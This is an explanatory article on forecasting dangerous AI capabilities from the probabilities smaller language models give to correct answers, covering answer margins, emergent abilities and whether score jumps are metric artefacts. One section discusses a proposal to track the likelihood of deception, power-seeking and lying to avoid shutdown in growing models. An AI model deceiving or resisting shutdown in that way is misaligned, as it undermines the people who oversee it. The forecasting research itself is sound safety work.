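# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities from the probabilities smaller models give to correct answers

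## What is being forecast, and from what evidence

Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities means estimating, before a model exists, whether it will be able to do things that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone build a weapon. Developers want the estimate early because safeguards take time to prepare, and governments want it because nobody can recall a model once its files are public. Testing today's model on the dangerous task works badly as a forecast when that model fails every time, because its score is zero whether the next model will also fail or will succeed on most attempts.

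Before a language model writes each piece of text, it computes a probability for every possible next piece. These probabilities are a second kind of evidence, because anyone with access to them can check how likely the right answer was even when the model wrote a wrong one. If the probability of the right answer rises from one model size to the next while the test score stays at zero, larger models may or may not start to answer correctly. A forecaster has to work out how often such a rise is followed by correct answers.

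### From tokens to the probability of an answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, shows how a model assigns probabilities to the next token after "So long and thanks for", using a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives "all" a raw score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5. The softmax function raises e to each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, but the calculation is the same. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

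There are several ways to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so it picks "all" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so it picks "that" 8% of the time. Lowering a setting called temperature moves sampling closer to greedy decoding. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The same model can therefore get different test scores depending on how its tokens are picked, even though what it has learned hasn't changed.

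To get the probability of a whole answer, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each taken after the question and the tokens before it:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × P(token 3 | question, tokens 1 and 2)

Suppose the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, an example Jurafsky and Martin also use. The answer has three tokens: "Charles", "Darwin" and a marker that ends the answer. The figures below are invented.

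| Token | Weaker model | Its logarithm | Stronger model | Its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Charles" | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| "Darwin" | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| end of answer | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Whole answer | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.12 | −2.12 |

Suppose that both models give "Alfred" a probability of 0.30 as the first token. Under greedy decoding, both start with "Alfred", get the question wrong and score zero, even though the right answer has become twelve times as probable. This increase is an example of a sub-threshold signal, which is a measurable change in a model's probabilities, partial progress, or a rare success that occurs while the model's ordinary test score is still at zero or at the level of guessing.

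The logarithm of the answer's probability is its log-likelihood. Taking logarithms turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, as the table shows, and keeps the numbers manageable. A correct solution of 500 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, which is too small for the 32-bit format in which computers often store such numbers. Its natural logarithm is about −347, which fits easily. Forecasters looking for early movement also need a logarithmic scale because it turns equal ratios into equal distances, so a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand is as visible as a rise from one in a hundred to one in ten.

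Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so long answers look improbable however good the model is. To correct for this, researchers usually divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens or characters. Using characters has an advantage when comparing models from different families, because the character count stays the same even though the models may split the text into different tokens.

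### Loss, scale and later training

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The developer feeds the network an enormous body of text, and at each position the network assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the loss at that position. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. The training program adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss. Forecasters use "pretraining loss" to mean this average on text that the model did not see in training. The exponential of the pretraining loss is called perplexity. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin warn that perplexities are hard to compare between models that divide text into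 tokens differently.

Pretraining loss and the log-likelihood of a correct answer are therefore the same kind of quantity, measured on different text. The loss is an average over text ranging from recipes to court rulings. Answers to questions about computer intrusion, for example, make up a tiny share of that text, so the average can improve whether or not the log-likelihood of those answers does.

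*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes a model's scale by the amount of computation used in training, the number of parameters and the quantity of training text. It measures computation in FLOPs, the number of elementary arithmetic operations. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. The loss falls with scale along regular curves, which researchers have followed over more than seven orders of magnitude. This regularity is the main reason people think they can forecast from small models.

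Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In the two stages Jurafsky and Martin describe, developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then use reinforcement learning or a similar method to make it favour responses that people prefer. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable outcome, such as writing a program that runs, and reward the attempts that work. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's International AI Safety Report. This makes forecasting harder, because the cleanest probabilities come from pretrained models, before the extensive post-training that the models people use have gone through.

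### Stating the target

A forecast should be specific enough for people to agree on whether it came true. "The next model will be able to hack" is too vague for that. A hypothetical forecast that could be settled is that a named company's next flagship model, after all its training and with a command line and ten hours per attempt, will take control of at least half of fifty test networks it has not encountered before, with at least nine out of ten attempts succeeding on each network counted.

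The choice of task matters because passing a multiple-choice quiz about network security is different from breaking into a network. The quiz is convenient because forecasters can look up the probability a model gives to each right answer. But using it to predict a break-in requires two inferences, one from the weaker model to the later one and another from knowledge to action. Evidence for the first inference does not support the second.

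A model that succeeds on 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k. Pass@100 may be the relevant measure for an attacker who can retry easily and recognise a success, but only pass@1 matters if the first failure sets off an alarm.

A forecast should specify the tools and time the model will have, because a model that can run its own code and read the error messages is in practice a different system from one that must get everything right in a single reply. It should also specify the model generation, which can't be identified from size alone. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, with 175 and 137 billion parameters, did about as well as guessing, while Google's PaLM did better than guessing with only 62 billion parameters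 and less computation. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. A forecast that specifies only a parameter count can therefore be wrong about the date by a wide margin.

It is easiest to fool oneself about the rate of success. A single correct answer shows that success is possible, but a robust capability means success at a stated rate, across repeated tries and variants of the task, under realistic conditions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how large the gap between the two can be. Their benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, explains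 that under the strict measure a model gets credit for a family only if it solves all four variants correctly across repeated attempts.

The five best of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try. Under a strict measure that required consistency, the five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Weaker models did much worse on the strict measure, with scores as low as 18.6% among twelve representative models. All twelve solved at least 98.5% of families under a lenient measure, which gives credit for a single success in four, so their lenient scores differed little.

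Some of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four prompts in a row right only 89% of the time. Rojas points out that the same compounding lowers success rates on long tasks. At 97% per step, a 23-step task succeeds slightly less than half the time. This assumes that the model never notices and repairs a mistake, though today's agents often do.

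Forecasters should not assume that the drop from 97% to 86% would be the same on dangerous tasks. The exam's questions are harmless, each takes a single reply, and the model has no tools. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, which matters little for writing malicious code. Forecasters still need to say which of the two rates they are predicting. The strict rate is not always the more important one, because an attacker who can easily retry can do damage with a model that is far from robust. A forecast that robust capability is two generations away therefore does not mean that models will be safe until then.

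### Can it, and will it

A model's abilities, meaning what it can do when someone sets it up to succeed, often differ from its tendencies, meaning what it ordinarily does. For example, a post-trained model that refuses to write an attack program gives the text of that program a very low probability right after the request. That low probability reflects the model's training to refuse, so it is poor evidence about whether the model could write the program if someone removed the refusals. A model may also give a high probability to the sentence "I would lie to avoid being shut down" and yet be very bad at lying.

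Log-likelihood suits abilities better than tendencies, because many tests of ability have a right answer. Even then, it can be hard to choose which text to measure. The answer to a sum is a few digits, but there are many ways to break into a server, and a model could be good at it while giving a low probability to the particular solution the tester wrote down. Tendencies have no right answer, so the tester has to write out the worrying behaviour and measure the probability the model gives it, preferably in a setting where nobody has asked for that behaviour, since almost any capable model can imitate a con artist when asked.

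### How the idea arose

In 2022 many researchers thought that important abilities appeared without warning. Under the usual definition, from Wei and colleagues, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA models showed the same pattern but did not improve sharply until 68 billion parameters.

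Flat scores had already misled researchers. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suspected the model's architecture or training objective and proposed a different design. PaLM later beat chance on the test with the same general design and about eight times the computation. No one could have told from the flat scores alone whether the model needed a different design or more computation.

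BIG-bench is a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. The paper that introduced it plots results for seven tasks on which scores turned sharply upward at some model size. On the same tasks, the log-likelihood of the correct answer per character rose smoothly. The models had been giving more and more probability to the right answers over the range of sizes where their scores showed no progress, so these probabilities seemed to offer a way to forecast the jumps.

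Wei and colleagues checked this on six BIG-bench tasks that LaMDA models had learned abruptly. In the range where scores stayed near chance, the loss on the correct answers fell on all six tasks, so models of up to about 27 billion parameters were improving even though their scores did not show it. A flat loss would have meant that the small models really were not improving. On the three tasks in which the model had to write out its answer, however, the loss also had a bend at the point where the scores took off. Wei and colleagues wrote that their analysis did not explain the jumps or make it possible to predict the scale at which a jump would occur.

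A post on an online forum for AI alignment researchers drew a bolder conclusion that same year. It discussed the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities improve so suddenly that people get no warning and no chance to practise controlling it. The post argued that if the probability of a correct answer rises before the ability appears, the same may be true of deception, power-seeking and situational awareness (a model's understanding of what it is and its circumstances). Researchers could write examples of such behaviour, measure their log-likelihood in a series of increasingly large models, and track the trend. They might even test remedies on the small models before the behaviour appeared in any model's output.

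This was an attractive idea, but its evidence came from a different kind of task. The BIG-bench tasks had short answers that were either right or wrong. The behaviours on the new list do not, and power-seeking at least is more a tendency than an ability, so a rising line would mean something different for them. The evidence was also incomplete for BIG-bench itself. The BIG-bench team and Wei and colleagues plotted tasks on which performance had jumped, but no model had ever beaten guessing on dozens of other BIG-bench tasks. If the log-likelihood of the right answer rose just as smoothly on those, a rising line would be no sign of a coming jump. Commenters on the post noticed this immediately, while arguing about whether abrupt changes happen inside the model or only in the scoring.

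After the discussion, the post's author clarified that the trend could show whether a worrying behaviour would eventually appear, but not exactly when. The author considered a rising log-likelihood a bad sign and "some evidence" of a future problem. It could help persuade people to take the risks of further scaling seriously and help researchers decide which failures to prepare for, but it could not be used to decide when to stop scaling.

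That retreat is sensible, but a forecast that something will happen eventually can never be proved false, because the forecaster can always reply that the models are still too small. To make the forecast testable, the forecaster has to name a later model, or at least a range of training computation, by which the capability should have appeared. The forecaster also has to name the signal in advance, because anyone with enough measures to choose from will always find one that rises. Even then, the signal is evidence only if it is more common before success than before failure, a comparison called the evidential likelihood ratio. The question is then how much more probable a stated signal in a weaker model makes a stated robust capability in a later one.

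## Measuring the right answer's probability or its lead over wrong answers

A forecaster with access to a model's probabilities can track the log-likelihood of the right answer or its lead over the wrong answers. The lead may matter more on multiple-choice questions, because the model answers correctly only when the right answer is more probable than every wrong one. The two measures can move in opposite directions, so forecasters who track different ones can disagree about whether the same models are getting closer to success.

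### The candidate measures

In this table, P is the probability of a whole answer given the question, and ℓ is the answer's log-likelihood.

| Measure | Formula | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | ℓ(right) | The text of the right answer |
| Log-likelihood per character or byte | ℓ(right) ÷ length of the answer | The same text |
| Gain from the question | ℓ(right) − log-likelihood of the same text without the question | A second run of the model |
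| Share among the choices | P(right) ÷ sum of P over all listed choices | The full list of choices |
| Answer margin | ℓ(right) − ℓ(most probable wrong answer) | The wrong answers that compete with the right one |
| Likelihood of a gold reference | ℓ(reference solution), usually divided by its length | A written solution known to be correct |

Anyone can compute all of these for a model whose files are public. For a closed model, usually only the developer can.

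The plain log-likelihood is the simplest score to compute, but it favours short answers. Suppose the question is which part of a cell supplies most of its energy, and a model gives "mitochondria" a log-likelihood of −6 and "DNA" −3. "DNA" has the higher raw score, but dividing by the number of characters gives −0.5 for "mitochondria" and −1.0 for "DNA", so the correct answer now scores higher. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length frequently favours long answers instead. This is probably in part because the end of a long word adds characters but barely lowers the log-likelihood, since the rest of "mitochondria" is easy to predict after "mitoch". Oostermeijer proposes a score with an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be, and it showed less length bias than either the raw or the length-divided score.

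No single correction for answer length suits every test. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) propose a testing standard, *OLMES*, that divides an answer's log-probability by its number of characters for five benchmarks, makes no correction for two, and measures how much the question raises the answer's probability for three. They noticed that dividing by characters slightly raised some models' scores on BoolQ, a yes-or-no benchmark, only because "yes" has one more character than "no". Length matters less when a forecaster tracks one fixed answer across a series of models, because dividing every value by the same number doesn't change the shape of the trend. It matters when the forecaster compares right answers with wrong ones, because their lengths can differ.

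Some answers are probable whatever the question is. Pointwise mutual information accounts for this by measuring how much more likely the answer becomes once the model has read the question (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*).

The answer margin is the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by the best wrong answer's. At a margin of −0.5, the right answer is 0.61 times as probable as the best wrong one, and above zero it is the most probable choice. If every choice becomes three times as probable, neither the margin nor the share changes. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) defines "margin" as the difference between the two probabilities, which triples in that case, so anyone comparing margins across papers has to check the definition. A positive margin guarantees a correct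 answer only when the model has to choose from the list, because a model that writes freely may give a wrong answer that isn't on it.

### A rise that brings success no nearer

The following figures are invented. They show one question with four choices, put to a smaller and a larger model.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the right answer | −4.0 | −3.0 |
| Log-likelihoods of the wrong answers | −3.5, −5.0, −5.5 | −2.4, −4.5, −5.0 |
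| Probability of the right answer | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| Share among the choices | 0.309 | 0.314 |
| Answer margin | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The right answer is 2.7 times as probable in the larger model as in the smaller one, but the best wrong answer is 3.0 times as probable. The right answer's share has hardly changed, and it trails the best wrong answer by slightly more. Both models choose the same wrong answer. A forecaster who had only a plot of the right answer's log-likelihood against model size would see a large rise and expect the model to start answering correctly soon.

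The forecaster also can't simply extend the lines. Two more steps of the same size would bring the right answer's log-likelihood to −1.0 and its rival's to −0.2, which are probabilities of 0.37 and 0.82. These sum to more than one, so at least one line has to bend before then, and the right answer's log-likelihood doesn't show which.

### From log-likelihood to a test score

The same thing happens on real benchmarks, and it's a large part of why test scores are hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) followed the calculation that turns log-likelihoods into scores for five families of language models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The families included Pythia, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and Cerebras-GPT, with seven sizes up to 13 billion.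 Some comparisons were between models of different sizes, and others were between saved copies of one model from different points in its training.

For each question, they calculated how closely the score followed training compute across the models in a family. They used three kinds of correlation, including rank correlation, which is 1 if the score rises whenever compute does and 0 if there is no such tendency. They then calculated the proportion of a benchmark's questions with a correlation above 0.75. The steps went as follows on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

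They started with the log-likelihood of the right answer. About 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75, whichever family they looked at.

Next they took the exponential of the log-likelihood to get a probability. This keeps the models in the same order, so the rank correlations did not change.

The next step was to divide the right answer's probability by the total probability of the listed choices, which gives the right answer's share. After this step, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75. Most of the drop in correlation happens at this step, while the score is still continuous.

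The last step marks the question right if the right answer has the largest share and wrong otherwise. This lowered the correlations again. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried replacing this step with the Brier score, which gives partial credit by adding up the squared errors in the shares, but this did not recover the correlation lost in the division. In the worked example above, the Brier score gets worse, rising from 0.755 to 0.805 (zero is perfect).

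The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the order of the measures, from log-likelihood at the top to accuracy at the bottom, held in 82.4% to 90.4% of the combinations they checked.

Whether a model picks the right answer also depends on how much probability it gives each wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong answer has 0.2 and the model is right. If one wrong answer has all of it, the model is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong choices tend to gain probability together as compute increases, but only loosely. Among questions where the right answer has the same probability, the probability on the wrong ones can differ by several orders of magnitude.

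These movements don't cancel out over a thousand questions, because shifting probability from one wrong answer to another changes the score only if one of the two was close to beating the right answer. The average probability on wrong answers therefore doesn't help much in predicting the score. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend for every wrong choice on every question, but leave open whether anyone can extrapolate these trends accurately.

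Log-likelihood follows compute best in this work, but I think recommending it to forecasters for that reason would misread what the correlation measures.

The log-likelihood of the right answer changes very regularly with compute but is only loosely connected to success. It can follow compute perfectly on a question that no model in the family gets right. The correlations measure only this regularity, and a forecaster also needs a measure that is connected to success. The right answer's margin over wrong answers is tightly connected to success but changes much less regularly with compute.

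### When all coherent text becomes more probable

A commenter on the 2022 forum post about the sharp left turn raised the same problem for dangerous behaviour. Larger models are better at producing coherent text of every kind, so the log-likelihood of a coherent, frightening passage should rise with scale even if the model is no more inclined or able to produce frightening text in particular. The commenter in effect suggested tracking the log-likelihood of the frightening text minus that of coherent text in general.

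The commenter pointed to an appendix figure by Wei and colleagues. It covers the three of their six BIG-bench tasks that were multiple-choice, and plots the probabilities of right and wrong answers as separate lines. The lines rose together at model sizes where accuracy stayed near chance. Accuracy rose substantially at the scale where the lines diverged.

The average log-likelihoods of right and wrong answers can both rise with model size, even though the probabilities must add up to one. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models give fewer extreme probabilities, so the averages contain fewer hugely negative logarithms. In a made-up case with two choices, a small model gives one choice 0.99 and the other 0.01, and the right answer gets the higher probability half the time. The average log-likelihood is −2.31 for both right and wrong answers. A larger model gives 0.6 and 0.4, and the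 right answer again gets the higher probability half the time. Both averages rise to −0.71, but accuracy is still 50% and the average margin is still zero. The right answer's log-likelihood rises only because the larger model's probabilities are less extreme.

This is good evidence against forecasting from the right answer's probability alone. It is also evidence that the average margin won't give much warning, because on these tasks the gap between right and wrong answers opened at about the same scale as accuracy rose. But the figure covers only three tasks, one of which has just 32 questions, and averages can hide changes on individual questions. If the margin rises from −5 to −1 on many questions but falls on others, the average may stay flat even though the model is now close to getting many more questions right. A forecaster should therefore count how many questions have margins just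 below zero.

For dangerous text, a matched control can serve as the wrong answer. To test whether models are getting better at planning an intrusion, a tester can write a working plan and a second plan of the same length and style with one fatal error. If the working plan's probability rises relative to the flawed plan's as models grow, the models are learning something about what works. An equal rise in both may only mean that the models are learning how such documents read. Measuring the probability of a harmless technical guide as well shows how much of the rise applies to technical writing in general.

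### Which measure has predicted better

Two groups have compared the measures on large numbers of models, and the plain probability of the right answer did better than the argument so far would suggest. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, with 14 sizes from 4 million to about 1 billion parameters. They tested whether results from small models could be used to predict which of two collections would produce the more accurate model at the largest size, a prediction that guessing would get right half the time.

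At small sizes, the probability of the right answer predicted the winner at least as well as accuracy, share or margin on most tasks. On two programming tests, it raised the proportion of correct predictions from little better than guessing to about 80%. For models with more than a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy, share and margin tended to predict better.

The total probability of all the answer choices, right and wrong, did about as well as the probability of the right answer. The total doesn't depend on which answer is right, so it can't measure whether the model knows the answer. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it reflects how much text on the subject the model has seen. That helps in choosing between two collections of training text, since the one with more relevant material will often produce the better model, but it helps much less in predicting whether a model will cross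 a threshold.

On two mathematics benchmarks, none of the measures predicted which collection would give the more accurate large model. But when Magnusson and colleagues changed the target from the large model's accuracy to the probability it gave to right answers, the small models' probabilities predicted the better collection more than 80% of the time. A forecast based on log-likelihood can therefore predict a large model's probabilities well but not its accuracy.

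*How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of scoring 26 models with 2 billion parameters each on 80 tasks in four languages. It favored scores that rose steadily during training, differed clearly from chance and ranked the models consistently. On these criteria, the probability of the right answer did better in 93% of its comparisons with other measures, and accuracy did better in 6%. For three larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 63% and 37%.

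These criteria favor a steady rise, whatever causes it. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard for judging which scoring method is best, and that a method can do well on all three criteria while measuring something narrow. The score for the gain from the question, which subtracts how probable the answer was without the question, won only 18% of its comparisons on steadiness among the small models. This fits the commenter's worry, since part of the steady rise in the other scores may come from answers becoming more probable in general, but the subtraction may also just add noise.

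The two studies support using the right answer's probability when success is still far off and giving more weight to its lead over wrong answers as success gets closer. The largest model in either study had 9 billion parameters, so we don't know when to shift that weight for today's leading models.

### Long solutions

Most dangerous tasks aren't multiple-choice. When the answer is a program or a plan, the forecaster can run a correct reference answer through the model and record the probability the model gives each token. The model doesn't have to write anything, so this works even when all its own attempts fail.

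The average log-likelihood over a solution's tokens can mislead badly, because it can rise more when routine tokens become slightly more likely than when the key idea becomes much more likely. For example, suppose a 500-token solution has 499 routine tokens with a probability of 0.9 each and one token that carries the key idea, with a probability of 0.001. The average log-likelihood is −0.119. If the key token's probability rises to 0.5, the model is five hundred times as likely to take the decisive step, and the average improves to −0.107. If instead the routine tokens rise to 0.92 and the key token stays at 0.001, the average improves to −0.097.

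Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried to get around this by measuring more than the average. They recorded ten measures at each token of a reference solution, including whether the token was among the model's top few candidates, its rank, and how far its probability fell below that of the model's most likely token. They combined each measure with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as giving rare tokens more weight, to produce 80 scores.

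They tested the scores on 18 reasoning models and six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. A combination of the 80 scores, fitted on four of the benchmarks, predicted the models' ranking on the other two with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The loss on ordinary web text had a correlation of 0.36. A single score chosen in the same way reached 0.54, and the best single score picked with hindsight reached 0.62. When the procedure had to pick a single score, it most often picked one that checks whether the model's most probable token matches the reference, with extra weight on rare tokens. This is roughly what the example of the key idea suggests.

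These results are encouraging for tasks that have written solutions. However, the "expert" solutions came from three strong AI models, and some reached wrong answers. The fitted combination also needs other benchmarks on which the models' results are already available. Patel and colleagues did not test the method on agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps and sees the results of its actions.

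When a tester measures the probability a model gives to each step of a reference solution, the reference supplies all the earlier steps, so they are correct. A model acting as an agent has to continue from its own earlier steps, including any mistakes. It can therefore give high probability to each step of a successful intrusion and still fail to complete the intrusion itself.

### Faults and how to check for them

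**Memorised test items.** If the training text included the test questions and answers, the right answer's log-likelihood rises because the model has seen that exact wording. Schaeffer and colleagues found that one model family, INCITE, behaved a little differently from the rest, and they speculate that benchmark questions had contaminated its training data. Using the answer margin doesn't fix this, since memorising the right answer also raises its probability relative to the wrong ones. The best check is to write new questions after the model's training data was collected and see whether the signal remains. Rewording the old answers takes less work, and if log-likelihood drops sharply for a rewording with the same meaning, that is a reason to suspect memorisation.

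Scores per token can mislead when models split text differently, as EleutherAI's *Multiple Choice Normalization* points out. Suppose model A splits a document into 100 tokens with a perplexity of 8, and model B splits it into 120 tokens with a perplexity of 6. B looks better because its perplexity is lower. But the total negative log-likelihood, which is the number of tokens times the natural logarithm of the perplexity, is 208 for A and 215 for B, so A predicted the document better. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* uses this formula to make models' scores comparable. Scores per character or byte also avoid the problem.

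A model may know the answer but word it differently from the tester. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman et al., 2021) gives the example of "computer" and "PC", which compete for probability although they mean the same thing. If a larger model shifts probability from the tester's chosen word to the other, the log-likelihood of the chosen word falls even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Testers can avoid this by listing the acceptable wordings and adding up their probabilities before taking the logarithm.

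**Wording of the question.** Qian and colleagues scored the same six Norwegian models in two reasonable ways, which differed in whether the prompt listed the choices, how scores were corrected for length, and a few other settings. The two methods ranked the models in largely opposite orders. Small models do especially badly when they have to answer with a letter, because they haven't yet learned the format. A forecaster who sees scores jump should check whether the models have only learned to answer with a letter. Using several prompts and a few solved examples made the scores more reliable at every model size that Qian and colleagues tested.

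**Several correct answers.** A model that has to divide its probability among several ways to break into a network can give each one a low probability even if it has learned them all. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) studied three commercial "decision models", which return a probability for each item on a list. One question asked for every passage that helps to establish whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. The correct answer was two passages, one giving each player's date of birth. All three systems gave more than 0.90 to Rubin's passage and less than 0.10 to Sharapova's.

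Among lists where a system ranked every correct choice above every incorrect one, between 28% and 50% still had a correct choice with less than an even share of the probability. When Munot gave the systems five identical copies of one correct choice, the average gap between the highest and lowest copy ran from 17 to 79 percentage points, and on most of the tests two of the systems nearly always preferred the first copy. Other language models may behave differently, but these results show that a correct answer can get a low probability for reasons unrelated to its content. Testers can add up the probabilities of all the correct answers, compare the total with that of the wrong ones, and repeat the test with the list in a different order.

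For the most dangerous tasks, testers may have no reference answer whose probability they can measure. A working solution is itself hazardous and needs guarding, few people can write one, and those who can may not be allowed to share it. Public solutions, such as accounts of old break-ins, are easy to get but are probably in the training data, so the model may have memorised them. Testers can instead use a harmless task that requires similar skills, but they must then also infer performance on the dangerous task from results on the harmless one.

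The margin also depends on which wrong answers the tester lists, because it is measured against the most probable of them. If they are all implausible, the margin will be misleadingly large. Testers can reduce this risk by having the model attempt the task several times and adding its failed attempts to the list, since these are wrong answers the model actually produces.

### What to report for each kind of task

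For multiple-choice questions, the forecaster should report each question's answer margin and the right answer's log-likelihood, along with the number of questions whose margin is just below zero. If only the log-likelihood is rising, the models are probably becoming more familiar with the subject, which is a weak reason to expect success. The reason is much stronger if negative margins are also rising toward zero.

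For questions with a short free-form answer, such as a number or a name, the measures to use are the combined probability of all acceptable wordings and its margin over the model's most common wrong answers. When the answer is a common word that the model might produce anyway, it is also worth measuring how much the question raises the answer's probability.

For programs, proofs and written plans, evaluators should measure the log-likelihood per character of a correct reference solution and compare it with that of a flawed version of the same solution. Alongside the average, they should report separate figures for the few steps that determine whether the solution succeeds. Someone who knows the subject has to mark these steps beforehand. If a task has several solutions, it is better to use several references than one.

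For long tasks with tools, such as taking control of a network, likelihoods are supporting evidence at best. They can show that a model recognises the right next step when it is given all the earlier steps done correctly. Partial progress and rare successes in actual attempts are closer to what is being forecast, so the forecaster should report those first.

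## Whether sudden jumps lie in the model or in the scoring

Forecasters became interested in log-likelihoods because test scores sometimes stay flat over several model sizes and then jump. If a jump comes only from the scoring, the models were improving all along, and forecasters may be able to predict the jump by measuring that improvement. But if something changes abruptly inside the model, smaller models may show no sign of the change.

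### The argument that jumps are a mirage

In 2023, two years before Schaeffer's work on wrong answers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers had created many of the reported jumps by their choice of metric. The argument starts from the regular fall in loss as models grow. If the loss on the tokens of a correct answer falls smoothly too, then the probability of getting each token right rises smoothly. But researchers usually score the answer with a thresholded metric, which changes only when an answer passes a cut-off. Exact match, for example, gives one point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. A model that gets each token right with probability p, and whose errors are independent, gets all L tokens of an answer right with probability p^L. These are the results for a ten-token answer:

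| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Log-likelihood of the answer | Exact-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.0 | −5.11 | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | −2.23 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | −1.05 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.51 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 90% |

The two middle columns are continuous metrics, which change with every small change in the model's probabilities. Raising the per-token probability from 0.60 to 0.80 halves the number of wrong tokens but adds only about ten points to the exact-match rate, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 49 points. The exact-match rate rises later when answers are longer. With 100 tokens, a model that gets each token right 95% of the time has an exact-match rate of 0.6%, and the rate reaches 37% at 0.99 and 90% at 0.999. Almost all of the visible progress on a long program would therefore come after the model is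 nearly perfect at single tokens.

Small tests make the jump look sharper. A model with a true success rate of 0.6% will score zero on a hundred-question test more than half the time, so it looks as if it can't do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues also blame the small number of large models, since a curve with few points at the top can look steeper than it is.

The formula is only an approximation, because token errors aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose answers are ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right 99% of the time on half the questions and 61% of the time on the other half. Applying the formula to its average accuracy of 80% gives an exact-match rate of 11%. Its actual rate is 46%, because it gets about 90% of the easier questions right. A forecaster who applies the formula to an average can predict far too low a rate, and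 should apply it to each question separately.

### What the experiments found

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy measured by exact match showed the familiar jump. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size, without a jump.

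They also generated more test questions and kept exact match as the score. On the bigger test, all four models did better than chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

The result from the bigger test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a new metric. Edit distance is an odd way to grade a sum. If each digit is a token and the right answer is 7,857, then 9,857 is one edit away and 7,799 is three edits away, even though 7,799 is much closer in value. A model could lower its edit distance by learning the usual length and first digits of the answers, without learning to carry. Four models are also very few for judging whether a curve is smooth.

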